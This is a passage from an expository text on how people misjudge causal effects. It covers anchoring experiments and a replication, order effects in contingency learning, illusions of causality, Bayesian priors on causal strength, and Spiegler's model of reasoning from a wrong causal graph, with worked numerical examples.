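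Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a better wine above an ordinary one. The overall level of their prices was arbitrary, but the prices still responded sensibly to differences they noticed between the products.

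Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable values. In their account, people have to choose one value from that range to answer the first question, and they then make later answers consistent with it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine will price the better one above $25.

The second experiment used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price. The 132 participants heard a 30-second sample. One group considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third got no anchor. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound, three times for each duration. The averages were 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents without an anchor. All three groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and the gap between the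 groups did not close over the nine rounds. There is no correct price for hearing a noise, but the anchors were assigned at random, so they are the natural explanation for the gap.

In a later experiment, participants bid against each other in groups of six to eight and saw everyone's bids on a board. Groups with a 10-cent anchor bid an average of 24, 38 and 67 cents for the three durations, while groups with a $1 anchor averaged 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11. Over time, bids converged within each group but not between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups. A learner who pooled one group's bids might mistake their growing agreement for growing accuracy. In the formula for pooling a crowd, an anchor that everyone shares is part of b.

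Ariely and colleagues also gave people several anchors in sequence and found that the first outweighed the latest. Participants heard three different sounds and considered 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. For the third sound, those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, even though they had just considered 90, while those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents just after considering 10.

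### A weaker replication

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the high-pitched sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average asking price was 19.6 euro cents after the low anchor and 25.2 after the high one, a difference of 29 percent, compared with 50 percent in the original. The standardised effect was 0.26, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with no effect. Both studies capped answers above 100 cents. Without the cap, the two averages in the replication were almost identical.

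Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the replication was too imprecise to count as a failure. Nearly half of its asking prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. They also pointed out that the anchor's effect, relative to that of a longer sound, was similar in both studies, and that other researchers had successfully repeated the social security experiment.

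The Bologna experiment is a reason to doubt that the effect is usually as large as in the original study, which nobody can reanalyse because its data are lost. But it doesn't show that anchoring is absent, and Maniadis and colleagues themselves warn against relying on one small study.

### Why people stay near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move towards what seems right, and stop too soon. Suppose someone would put a remedy's effect at 10 percentage points without an anchor, but starts from an anchor of 60, and each adjustment closes a third of the remaining gap between the estimate and 10. The estimate goes from 60 to 43, then 32, then 25. If the person stops there, (2/3)³ of the original gap remains, or about 30 percent.

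Lieder and colleagues argue in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018) that stopping early can be a sensible use of limited time. Each adjustment takes effort, and later adjustments improve the estimate less. In the example, the first step removes 17 points of error and a fourth would remove only 5, so a busy person might reasonably stop after three.

This suggests that people should anchor less when they are paid more for accuracy. But Tversky and Kahneman's payments did not reduce anchoring. When Ariely and colleagues made the sounds ten times longer and the payments ten times larger, people with high social security numbers still asked for $5.76 on average, and people with low ones asked for $3.55. These results count against a simple version of the theory, although extra effort would do little to help someone who doesn't know which way to adjust.

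A rival explanation, associated with the psychologists Strack and Mussweiler, is selective recall. To decide whether a remedy could add 60 points, people look for reasons why it might, and remember friends who took it and recovered quickly. Those memories influence their own estimate. If this is right, asking people why 60 might be wrong should help, but giving them more time may not help much.

People might also take the anchor as a hint, in which case moving towards it would be reasonable. This explanation is hard to believe when the anchor is a social security number. It also fits badly with the experiment that used three anchors, because people who treated the amounts as information should have reached the same final judgment regardless of the order in which they saw them. The explanations can all be partly true, and Ariely and colleagues do not choose between the psychological accounts.

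### The anchor calculation

A simple model treats each judgment as a weighted average:

judgment = 0.7 × own estimate + 0.3 × anchor

The 0.3 is only illustrative, though it matches the share of the gap that remained after three steps of adjustment. If the model holds, the anchor's weight in an experiment is the difference between two groups' answers divided by the difference between their anchors. Weights calculated this way from the published figures differ greatly.

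| Experiment | Anchors | Typical answers | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, African countries in the UN | 10 and 65 percent | 25 and 45 percent | 0.36 |
| Ariely and colleagues, price for hearing a sound | 10 and 50 cents | 40 and 60 cents | 0.49 |
| Ariely and colleagues, auction | 10 and 100 cents | 43 and 130 cents | 0.97 |
| Maniadis and colleagues, price for hearing a sound | 10 and 50 cents | 20 and 25 cents | 0.14 |

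Now suppose that three remedies add 10, 20 and 40 percentage points to the chance of recovery, and that a person would estimate all three correctly without an anchor. With a weight of 0.3, the person gives these answers:

| Own estimate | Judgment with an anchor of 60 | Judgment with an anchor of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 7 |
| 20 | 32 | 14 |
| 40 | 46 | 28 |

The order is correct within each session. But if a learner compares the first remedy's score from the high-anchor session with the second remedy's score from the other session, the first scores higher, 25 to 14, although it is only half as effective.

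To see when a comparison cancels the anchor, write w for the anchor's weight, x₁ and x₂ for the person's own estimates, and a₁ and a₂ for the anchors at the time of each judgment. Subtracting one judgment from the other gives

difference between judgments = (1 − w)(x₁ − x₂) + w(a₁ − a₂)

If the two judgments share an anchor, the last term is zero. The person still judges the better remedy to be better, but the gap shrinks to 70 percent of its true size. A learner with a Boltzmann-rational model interprets this as a smaller β. In the earlier example, with remedies 20 points apart, the person now picks the better one 80 percent of the time instead of 88. In this case, the learner can treat the error as noise and still rank the remedies correctly.

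If the anchors differ, the better remedy is judged worse whenever the anchors favor the other one by more than (1 − w)/w times the real gap. For a weight of 0.3, that factor is about 2.3, so the anchors must differ by more than about 23 points to reverse a 10-point advantage and by more than 70 to reverse a 30-point one. This is why the third remedy is still judged better than the first, by 28 to 25, even when it has the low anchor and the first has the high one.

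A shared anchor doesn't cancel out of a comparison between two items if it has more weight for one than for the other, which may happen when people know less about one of them. Suppose an unfamiliar remedy adds 10 points and a familiar one adds 20, and the anchor's weights are 0.5 and 0.1. With an anchor of 60, the person rates the unfamiliar remedy higher, at 35 against 24. The first experiment by Ariely and colleagues may include a real case of such a reversal. Students with the lowest social security numbers offered more for chocolates than for the trackball ($9.55 against $8.64), and those with the highest offered more for the trackball ($26.18 against $20.64). But each of these groups had only about 11 students, so the reversal could be chance.

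The anchor also doesn't cancel when a person compares an anchored estimate with something the anchor hasn't shifted. Suppose a remedy is worth its price only if it adds at least 30 points. Only the third remedy qualifies, but a person would judge that two do with an anchor of 60 and that none do with an anchor of 0.

Asking for choices instead of numbers gives only partial protection. After the experiment with higher stakes, participants ranked the sound among annoyances such as missing a bus, and their anchors did not detectably affect the ranking. After the experiment with three anchors, participants chose between the sound and a painful squeeze in a vise. The anchors had no significant effect on this choice either, but with 44 participants only a large effect would have been detectable.

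In another experiment, however, the anchoring question was a choice. Ariely and colleagues asked people whether they would rather drink vinegar mixed with Gatorade or listen to the sound for a set time, which was one minute for some people and three minutes for others. People who first considered one minute later put up with an average of 82 seconds of sound to avoid the drink, and those who first considered three minutes put up with 162 seconds.

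The additive formula is an approximation. It implies that an anchor shifts all prices by the same amount, but in the auction the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups grew from 23 cents for the shortest sound to $1.44 for the longest. Subtracting one price from another would not have removed the anchor's effect, even though the prices were in the right order.

Whether more answers help depends on where the anchors come from. If each session starts from 0 or 60 with equal probability, the average judgments of the three remedies approach 16, 23 and 37. The levels are still wrong, but the order is right. If every session starts from the same anchor, such as a worked example at the top of a form, each remedy's error stays the same however many people fill in the form. Asking about more remedies in a single session doesn't help either, because the same anchor shifts all the answers,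 which a noisy-oracle model would wrongly count as independent. (Randomising the anchor can also reveal how much weight it has.)

### First evidence and causal strength

These experiments show that arbitrary numbers can shift estimates of percentages, arithmetic products, prices and durations. Such numbers would plausibly shift estimates of causal effects too, but that is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments tested causal judgments. The experiments on causal effects test how the first evidence a person sees influences their judgment. Early evidence is relevant, unlike a social security number, so the possible error is giving it too much weight.

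Dennis and Ahn (2001), in *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, showed students the records of 40 patients one at a time. Each record said whether the patient had eaten an exotic plant and whether the patient had a certain physical reaction. In one block of 20 records, 9 of the 10 patients who ate the plant had the reaction, as did 1 of the 10 who didn't. The contingency, ΔP, is the first rate minus the second, so it was +0.8. In the other block the two rates were swapped, so the contingency was −0.8. Over all 40 records it was zero.

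The students rated the plant's effect from −100 (strongly prevents the reaction) to 100 (strongly causes it). Their average rating was 17 when the positive block came first and −3 when the negative block did. This stronger influence of early evidence is called a primacy effect. In a second experiment, half of the 62 participants were offered $5 for accurate ratings, which made no difference, and the corresponding overall averages were 12 and −7. In a third experiment, with 80 records, the averages were 18 and −6, compared with 3 when the two kinds of evidence were evenly mixed.

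These shifts are modest. If a rating is 100 times a weighted average of the two blocks' contingencies, the first block had 56 or 57 percent of the weight in each experiment, compared with 50 percent if both blocks counted equally.

The belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn proposed in 1992, describes how such an imbalance could arise. In its version for numerical estimates, the current belief serves as the anchor for the next update:

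new belief = old belief + w × (new evidence − old belief)

Here w is the weight of the new evidence. If it is 1 for the first piece, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, the final belief is the plain average and order makes no difference. If w stays constant, each new piece dilutes all the earlier ones, so the latest evidence has the most influence (recency). If w falls faster than in the plain average, the earliest evidence has the most influence (primacy). If each of Dennis and Ahn's blocks counts as one piece of evidence, a w of 0.44 for the second block gives a final belief of 80 + 0.44 × (−80 − 80), or about 10. That is close to half the difference between the two orders in the first experiment. The model also predicts that people who answer after every piece of evidence will tend towards recency, and people who answer once, at the end of a short and simple series, towards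 primacy.

But primacy is not a general rule. In *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, Rottman and Zhang (2025) had 186 people learn on their phones whether an imaginary medicine caused a side effect. The contingency was 0 in one half of the 24 events and 0.67 in the other. Participants did the task once with the events seconds apart and once with one event a day. Neither version produced primacy. The fast version had no significant order effect, and the slow one produced modest recency on four of five measures, but the difference between the versions was not significant in the main analysis.

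The results may differ partly because Rottman and Zhang's participants predicted the side effect at every event, whereas Dennis and Ahn's only watched until the end. Rottman and Zhang's review of earlier experiments also found both primacy and recency, usually small. Marsh and Ahn (2006), in *Order effects in contingency learning*, suggest that task complexity may explain the mixed findings. They propose that people form a first hypothesis from early evidence and then adjust it too little. Rottman and Zhang report that a heavier working-memory load shifts judgments towards recency, which would make sense if people need working memory to form and keep that first hypothesis.

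Recency can also be reasonable. Rottman and Zhang's participants noticed that the medicine's effect had changed, and someone deciding whether to keep taking a medicine should care most about how it works now. But participants in the slow version also showed recency when asked for the average over all 24 days, where it was an error.

A first hypothesis can also change how a person interprets later evidence. *Dynamic Interpretations of Covariation Data* (Ahn, Marsh and Luhmann, 2007) suggests that someone who already thinks the plant causes the reaction will explain away the exceptions. They would assume that a patient who ate the plant without reacting lacked some precondition, and that a patient who reacted without eating it did so from another cause. Someone who first saw mostly negative evidence would instead dismiss the cases that support a causal link as coincidence. Two people could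 therefore interpret many of the same 40 records differently.

The starting point can be a whole causal graph instead of a number. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2017), Bramley and colleagues model people who keep one graph in mind and revise it one arrow at a time. Suppose someone's graph of the cold remedy has a single arrow, from the remedy to recovery. Removing it would leave the 36-point gap between users and non-users unexplained, so the person has a reason to keep it. Once they add an arrow from severity to recovery, they no longer need the first arrow to explain the gap and can drop it, but a person who never thinks of severity will keep the false arrow.

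## Misjudging the strength of an effect from experience

People can misjudge an effect even when nobody has suggested a number for them to anchor on and the evidence is a fair sample of cases. In the best-studied example, people see patients recover just as often without a treatment as with it, yet usually conclude that it works to some degree.

### Three measures of a causal relationship

Most of these experiments involve one possible cause and one outcome, each either present or absent. Four counts then describe everything a participant sees.

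| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | a | b |
| Not treated | c | d |

In these terms, the contingency is the difference between the two recovery rates:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Like the cold remedy's 36-point gap, ΔP can be misleading if something like severity influences who gets the treatment.

The psychologist Patricia Cheng argued in 1997 that people judge a cause by how often it produces the effect in cases where the effect would otherwise be absent, rather than by ΔP. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) illustrates the difference with two chemicals that might switch on a gene in mice. The first raises the number of mice with an active gene from 30 out of 60 to 36 out of 60, and the second from 54 out of 60 to all 60. ΔP is 0.1 for both. But the first chemical seems to have worked on only 6 of the 30 mice it could have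 affected, and the second on all 6.

Cheng's measure, causal power, is the probability that a cause produces the outcome in a case where nothing else would. Suppose other causes bring about recovery with probability w₀ and the treatment independently does so with probability w₁. A treated patient then stays ill only if both fail, which has probability (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁). The untreated recovery rate gives w₀, and solving for w₁ gives

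causal power = ΔP / (1 − untreated recovery rate)

This is 0.2 for the first chemical and 1 for the second. For a cause that prevents the outcome, the formula is −ΔP divided by the rate without the cause.

Both measures describe how strong a relationship is, assuming there is one. Griffiths and Tenenbaum propose that people are often judging whether there is a relationship at all. Their measure, causal support, compares a graph with an arrow from cause to outcome with a graph that lacks it:

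causal support = log [P(data | arrow) / P(data | no arrow)]

Calculating each probability means averaging over all values of w₀ and w₁ from 0 to 1, treating every value as equally likely. Unlike the other two measures, causal support depends on the number of cases.

The wording of a causal question affects what people report. Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, found that both the average answer and how much people agree can change substantially depending on whether they are asked if a link exists, how strong it is, or what they predict will happen.

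### A treatment that does nothing

Suppose a doctor treats 40 of 50 patients. Of the 40 treated patients, 32 recover, as do 8 of the 10 untreated patients. Both recovery rates are 80 percent, so ΔP and causal power are zero.

Causal support is slightly negative, at −0.40. The data are 0.67 times as probable with a causal arrow as without one, so someone who started at even odds should still believe there is a 40 percent chance that the treatment helps. Fifty patients are not enough to rule out a small benefit, particularly when only ten went untreated.

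Now suppose that someone finds the treated patients who recovered especially memorable and counts each of them twice. The treated recovery rate then seems to be 64 out of 72, or 89 percent. The rate for untreated patients is 80 percent, so the treatment appears to add 9 percentage points.

A person could also get a positive answer without overweighting any cell. They might count the cases that fit the idea that the treatment works (treated and recovered, untreated and still ill) and subtract the cases that don't. That gives 34 − 16 = 18, or +36 on a scale from −100 to 100. The score is positive because treatment and recovery are both common, so they often coincide.

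### Illusions of causality in the laboratory

Helena Matute, Fernando Blanco, Miguel Vadillo and other psychologists call this error an illusion of causality. In the usual experiment, participants imagine that they are doctors. They learn about patients one at a time, seeing whether each patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. They then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100.

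*Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García‐Arch, Rodríguez‐Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) describes a study by Torres and colleagues in which 27 of 36 treated patients and 9 of 12 untreated patients recovered, or 75 percent of each group. Only 3 percent of participants rated the drug at zero, and 87 percent rated it at 50 or more.

The illusion is stronger when the outcome is common (the outcome-density effect) and when the cause is common (the cause-density effect). *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* (Shankar, Byrom and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in the same 85 people. Each participant saw four blocks of 40 patients, and in every block the drug made no difference. The rating slider had no handle until the participant responded, so that a starting position would not anchor the rating.

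The average rating was 44 when 80 percent of patients recovered and 19 when 20 percent did, a very large effect (standardised size 1.49). With recovery fixed at 50 percent, the average rating was 43 when 80 percent of patients took the drug and 31 when 20 percent did, a smaller effect (0.54). Two further experiments, with 96 and 97 participants, produced similar results. It made little difference whether participants learned about the drug or the recovery first.

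The cause-density effect was also less reliable. Among people tested for it in their second session, after a session that varied recovery, the difference was only 6 points and not statistically significant.

The rating scale probably accounts for part of the illusion. If people's errors are symmetrical around zero with a standard deviation of 20, but the scale doesn't allow negative answers, everyone who would have answered below zero has to answer zero, and the average rises to 8. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* makes this criticism of one-sided scales. On Dennis and Ahn's two-sided scale, evenly mixed evidence led to an average rating of only 3. But this cut-off can't explain why 87 percent of people would choose 50 or more.

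### Choosing when to act

Outside the laboratory, people usually decide when to try a remedy. García‐Arch and colleagues report that when participants can choose which patients get the drug, those who give it more often tend to develop stronger illusions that it works. This resembles confirmation bias, because treating a patient can produce an apparent success without showing whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

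Treating more patients doesn't change the recovery rate of either the treated or the untreated, but it changes the four counts. Suppose 80 percent of patients recover whether or not they are treated. If a doctor treats 25 of 50 patients, we expect 20 treated patients to recover and 5 not to, and the same among the untreated. The favourable cases are treated patients who recover and untreated patients who don't, and subtracting the unfavourable cases from these gives zero. The same rule gives +18 if the doctor treats 40 patients and +24 if the doctor treats 45, although the treatment still has no effect. A doctor who treats everyone cannot calculate ΔP, because there are no untreated patients to compare.

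Shankar and colleagues' participants had no choice about who took the drug, and frequent treatment still raised their ratings. When people do have a choice, those who already believe in a drug may give it more often, so strong illusions could also cause frequent treatment.

### More cases and better questions

The illusion does not seem to come only from having too little evidence. Barberia and colleagues repeated Torres and colleagues' 48 cases six times, for a total of 288. One group rated the drug only at the end. Their ratings were similar to those a second group gave after the first 48 cases, so the extra patients seem to have made little difference.

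The second group rated the drug after every block of 48 and also estimated how many of 100 new patients would recover with the drug and how many without it. Their ratings fell slightly over the six blocks. Barberia and colleagues suggest that the repeated questions taught people to consider the untreated patients. The estimates fit this explanation, because those for recovery without the drug rose while those for recovery with it did not change.

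García‐Arch and colleagues reanalysed the 75 people in the second group and found two patterns that were not visible in the average. The illusion stayed stable in 59 percent of them and gradually shrank in the other 41 percent. The same two patterns appeared in a replication and in a preregistered study with a nationally representative British sample. In the British study, participants then chose which patients to treat. People whose illusion had shrunk gave the drug less often, so they saw more untreated cases, which could reduce the illusion further.

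Teaching people the scientific method can also help, though *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* found only partial protection. Both approaches direct attention to the comparison with untreated cases, which seeing more patients apparently doesn't do on its own.

### Learning that has not finished

One explanation is that people learn associations gradually and stop before they have finished. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of associative learning, each case changes the strength of every cue present in proportion to the surprise:

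change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the cues present)

The outcome is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. The two cues are the treatment and the background, which is always present. Early recoveries are surprising, so both cues gain strength when a treated patient recovers. When an untreated patient recovers, only the background gains strength. As the background comes to predict recovery, the treatment loses strength it gained earlier. With enough cases and a small learning rate, the treatment's strength approaches ΔP.

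If 80 percent of patients get the treatment, 80 percent recover regardless, and the learning rate is 0.1, the treatment's average strength rises to 0.32 after about 17 patients, then falls to 0.25 after 50 and 0.03 after 288. The model produces an early illusion, but at this learning rate the illusion should have nearly vanished by the end of Barberia and colleagues' experiment. With a learning rate of 0.01, the strength would be about 0.30 after 288 patients, so the experiment rules out fast associative learning but not slow learning.

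### Prior expectations about causes

A Bayesian learner can also rate a useless treatment above zero. The possible strengths run from 0 to 1, so averaging over those the learner still finds plausible gives a positive number, unless the learner is certain that the strength is exactly zero. Its size depends on the prior, which is what the learner expected before seeing any patients.

Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, propose that people expect causes to be "sparse and strong", meaning few in number but powerful. For a cause that produces an outcome, their prior is

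P(w₀, w₁) ∝ exp(−α(w₀ + 1 − w₁)) + exp(−α(1 − w₀ + w₁))

The first term is largest when the treatment is the only strong cause, and the second is largest when the background is the only strong cause. The parameter α sets how strongly people hold this expectation, and α = 0 gives a flat prior. Lu and colleagues set α to 5. They justify the prior by arguing that people have limited mental capacity, and that a few strong causes are easier to learn and more useful for prediction than many weak ones.

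Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, tried to measure the prior instead. Each participant saw how often a gene was active in 16 DNA samples without a protein and 16 with it. They then estimated the strength of the background causes and of the protein. A computer used those two estimates as the true strengths to generate the next set of samples, and so on for 12 rounds. If people update by Bayes' rule and draw each answer at random from their updated beliefs, their answers eventually follow the prior, whatever the starting data.

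The 432 participants' average estimate of the protein's strength ended near 80 out of 100, whether the sequence started at 30 or 70. Contrary to a sparse-and-strong prior, people did not seem to expect the background to be weak when the protein was strong. In a later experiment, 360 participants also expected strong causes when the story was about a physical detector, an allergy medicine, music for dogs or psychic powers.

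To test the priors, Yeung and Griffiths collected judgments about genes from another 432 people, covering 810 sets of counts. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the predictions was 13.5 points with the measured prior, 16.7 with a flat one and 21.6 with the sparse-and-strong one. But the priors measured with questions about dogs and psychics predicted these judgments better than the prior measured with questions about genes, so the measurements are probably only approximate.

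The method also can't easily separate an expectation from a bias in reading the evidence. If people slightly overrated the protein in every round for some other reason, such as overweighting one cell of the contingency table, each inflated answer would be used to generate the next set of data. The answers could then drift upwards and look like a prior for strong causes.

### Are these judgments reasonable?

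Some psychologists argue that people's apparently mistaken ratings of causal strength are reasonable conclusions from little data. Griffiths and Tenenbaum make the best case for this view with the outcome-density effect. In an experiment by Buehner and Cheng, participants saw eight cases with a possible cause and eight without it. Even when the outcome was equally common in both sets of cases, participants gave the cause higher ratings when the outcome was more common overall.

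ΔP and causal power cannot explain this pattern, but causal support can. If the outcome occurs in none of the 16 cases, the cause had eight clear chances to produce it and failed each time. Someone who started at even odds should reduce the probability of an arrow to 10 percent. If the outcome occurs in all 16 cases, the cause had no chance to make a visible difference, and the probability should be about 58 percent. Across all sets of counts in the experiment, causal support correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with 0.89 for ΔP and 0.88 for causal power.

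The same argument works for the 50 patients. If someone asks how many of 100 patients who would stay ill without the treatment would recover with it, a Bayesian's best estimate depends on the prior as follows.

| Prior for the treatment's strength | Estimate out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Flat | 32 |
| Sparse and strong, with α = 5 | 16 |
| Average of 80, with few weak causes (density proportional to w₁³) | 55 |
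| Average of 80, with most causes almost perfect or almost useless | 23 |

The last row uses a U-shaped distribution with about the average and spread that Yeung and Griffiths measured. Its estimate is low because eight treated patients stayed ill. That makes an almost perfect treatment very unlikely and leaves mainly the almost useless ones, so expecting strong causes doesn't always raise the estimate. But none of the four answers is zero, and a rating of 20 or 30 after 50 patients is not in itself an error.

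This defence fits other results less well. It implies that the illusion should shrink as evidence accumulates. With a flat prior, the estimate for Barberia and colleagues' drug should fall from 28 after 48 patients to 15 after 288. A prior for stronger causes could raise both figures, but the estimate should still fall clearly. The group that gave only one rating showed no sign of this fall.

The cause-density effect is also a problem. The table compares Shankar and colleagues' average ratings with the estimates of a Bayesian with a flat prior. The last column comes from the rule that subtracts unfavourable cases from favourable ones, counting each treated recovery twice.

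| Condition | Treated who recovered | Untreated who recovered | Average rating | Bayesian estimate | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery common | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 44 | 31 | 40 |
| Recovery rare | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| Treatment common | 16 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 43 | 20 | 40 |
| Treatment rare | 4 of 8 | 16 of 32 | 31 | 26 | 10 |

The Bayesian estimates reproduce most of the outcome-density effect, with a gap of 19 points compared with the 25 that Shankar and colleagues observed, but they reverse the cause-density effect. The counting rule predicts the right direction for both effects, but it makes them equally large, when the observed cause-density effect was half the size of the outcome-density effect. A different prior or different weights might fit better. On this evidence, uncertainty and prior expectations can explain why ratings are above zero and why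 they rise with the recovery rate, but people also seem to give too much weight to treated recoveries, or too little to untreated patients.

### Which errors average out

A noisy-oracle model can account for the errors that come from people seeing different patients. If the true recovery rate without treatment is 80 percent, the rate each person sees among ten untreated patients has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Averaging over 100 people who each saw their own ten patients reduces this to 1.3 points.

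Averaging people's judgments does not remove the illusion, because most people err in the same direction. The illusion is therefore part of b, the shared error in the formula for pooling a crowd. Even purely random errors can contribute to b if the scale stops at zero. Estimating each person's reliability from their agreement with the others may not help either, because people who keep the illusion can outnumber those who correct it, as they did among the 75 people whose data García‐Arch and colleagues reanalysed.

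Comparing treatments cancels the error only if people have seen them under similar conditions. Two useless remedies for the same cold, used equally often, should get similar ratings. But suppose one remedy is useless for an illness from which 80 percent of people recover anyway, while another raises the recovery rate for a different illness from 10 to 30 percent. With 20 treated and 20 untreated patients for each, the counting rule gives the useless remedy a score of 40 and the useful one a score of 35. A learner that models people as Boltzmann-rational would conclude from their choices that the useless remedy does more good.

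A learner can predict this error from how common the illness, the recovery and the treatment are in people's experience. It can expect people to overrate the treatment's effect where recovery and treatment are both common. A noisy-oracle model can't use this information, because its only adjustment is to give every answer less weight.

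## Judging effects from a wrong causal graph

Someone who knows every relevant statistic can still misjudge an effect if their causal graph has the wrong arrows between the variables. The economist Ran Spiegler has modeled such a person, and his model predicts the error from that person's graph and the true statistics.

### True statistics and false arrows

Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, describes a decision-maker who fits a subjective causal graph to the long-run frequencies of several variables, one of which is the decision-maker's own action. Any set of frequencies obeys the chain rule of probability. For three variables it is

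P(x, y, z) = P(x) × P(y | x) × P(z | x, y)

The person shortens this product. In each factor they keep only the variables that their graph G shows as direct causes:

P_G(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁ in G) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ in G)

In this factorisation formula, the factors on the right are true probabilities, and P_G is what the person believes. If G is the chain x → y → z, the last factor is P(z | y) instead of P(z | x, y), so the person ignores any further information x gives about z once y is known. To judge an action, they set its value and use these probabilities to work out the effects along the arrows.

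Spiegler's 2014 working paper of the same title points out that extra arrows in a graph don't distort beliefs, because the extra factors still take their values from the true frequencies. Only missing, reversed or redirected arrows do. The model can't explain why people who see equal recovery rates with and without a drug rate the drug's effect above zero, because an arrow from drug to recovery, fitted to equal rates, gives an effect of zero.

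A wrong causal graph explains neglected confounding. In the cold remedy example, someone who leaves out severity and draws a single arrow from remedy to recovery will attribute the whole 36-point gap in recovery between users and non-users to the remedy. Someone who thinks the remedy makes colds mild will reach the same figure. Mild colds are 60 points more common among users, and recovery is 60 points more common in mild colds, so the perceived effect is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

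A long chain of plausible links can lead someone to infer an effect between two uncorrelated variables. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, describe a result by Eliaz and colleagues about a researcher who wants to know whether salt shortens life. Lifespans take decades to measure, so the researcher multiplies the correlation between salt and blood pressure by the correlation between blood pressure and longevity. If salt and longevity are uncorrelated, the squares of those two correlations can't add up to more than 1. The product can still reach 0.5, when each correlation is about 0.71. With three links it can reach 0.65, with ten links 0.88, and with enough links it can get arbitrarily close to 1.

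### The dieter calculation

Spiegler's best-known example is the Dieter's Dilemma, in which a person, here called Dora, mistakes a symptom for a cause. A diet and good health both make a blood marker normal, but the diet has no effect on health. The true graph is diet → marker ← health, but Dora believes it is diet → marker → health.

Half of all people diet, and half of both dieters and non-dieters are healthy, which makes four equally large groups. The marker is normal in anyone who diets or is healthy.

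| Diet | Health | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | Normal |
| Yes | Poor | Normal |
| No | Good | Normal |
| No | Poor | Abnormal |

Dora knows all of these frequencies. The marker is normal in every dieter and in half of the non-dieters. Health is good in two of the three groups with a normal marker, and in nobody with an abnormal one. Through her graph, she calculates:

- chance of good health with the diet: 1 × 2/3 = 2/3
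- chance of good health without it: 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3

The perceived effect is 1/3, or 33 percentage points, and the true effect is 0. Dora will give the same answer if asked again next week, because her calculation will be the same. Anyone else with her graph and data will give it too, so sampling more such people doesn't reduce the error.

Dora's forecasts are correct on average. She expects 2/3 of dieters and 1/3 of non-dieters to be healthy, and the two groups are the same size, so she correctly expects half of everyone to be healthy. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (2016), Spiegler proves that a person's forecasts are free of systematic bias for all possible data if and only if their graph is "perfect". A graph is perfect if every two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. Dora's chain meets this condition because no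 variable in it has more than one direct cause.

A different false graph would give a different error from the same table. Someone who treats the marker as a separate influence on health might compare only people whose marker is normal. Half of the dieters in that group are healthy, but all of the non-dieters are, so the diet seems to reduce the chance of good health by 50 percentage points. Economists call the marker a "bad control", and *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) models people who make this mistake.

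Real people also reverse causal arrows. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a survey by Binetti and others in which 60 percent of Americans believed that high interest rates cause high inflation and supported cutting rates to fight it. Central banks raise rates because inflation is high, so the two do move together. In Spiegler's working paper, a government makes the same kind of error. Public debt is low if the government cuts spending or if growth is high, but the government thinks that low debt causes growth. The arithmetic is identical to Dora's, with austerity in place of the diet, low debt in place of the normal marker, and growth in place of health.

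### The error depends on what other people do

If a share d of people diet, the marker is normal in a share (1 + d)/2 of the population. Half of the population is healthy, always with a normal marker, so the chance of good health given a normal marker is 1/(1 + d). The diet raises the chance of a normal marker by 1/2, which makes the perceived effect

1 / (2(1 + d))

The perceived effect of dieting on health falls from 50 points when hardly anyone diets to 25 when almost everyone does. As dieting becomes more common, a larger share of the people with normal markers are in poor health, so a normal marker looks like a weaker sign of good health.

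The perceived effect can disappear if the marker is sometimes wrong. The last column of the table shows the case where the marker gives the opposite reading in 10 percent of people.

| Share of people who diet | Perceived effect, exact marker | Perceived effect, marker wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 50 points | 32 points |
| 25% | 40 | 25 |
| 50% | 33 | 19 |
| 90% | 26 | 7 |
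| Almost everybody | 25 | 0 |

A learner that finds Dora overrates diets by 33 points in one population therefore can't correct her by subtracting 33 in others, because her error changes with the population she observes even though her graph stays the same. But a learner that knew her graph and each population's statistics could predict the error in every row.

The data also contradict her graph. If diet affected health only through the marker, dieters and non-dieters with the same marker reading would be equally healthy. But among people with a normal marker, half of the dieters and all of the non-dieters are healthy. A simpler comparison contradicts the graph just as strongly, since half of the dieters and half of the non-dieters are healthy overall.

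The believer's graph for the cold remedy is Markov equivalent to the true one, so no amount of data on observed frequencies could count against it. This makes the error harder to correct than one in a false graph that the right table of frequencies would refute.

### Why Dora doesn't notice

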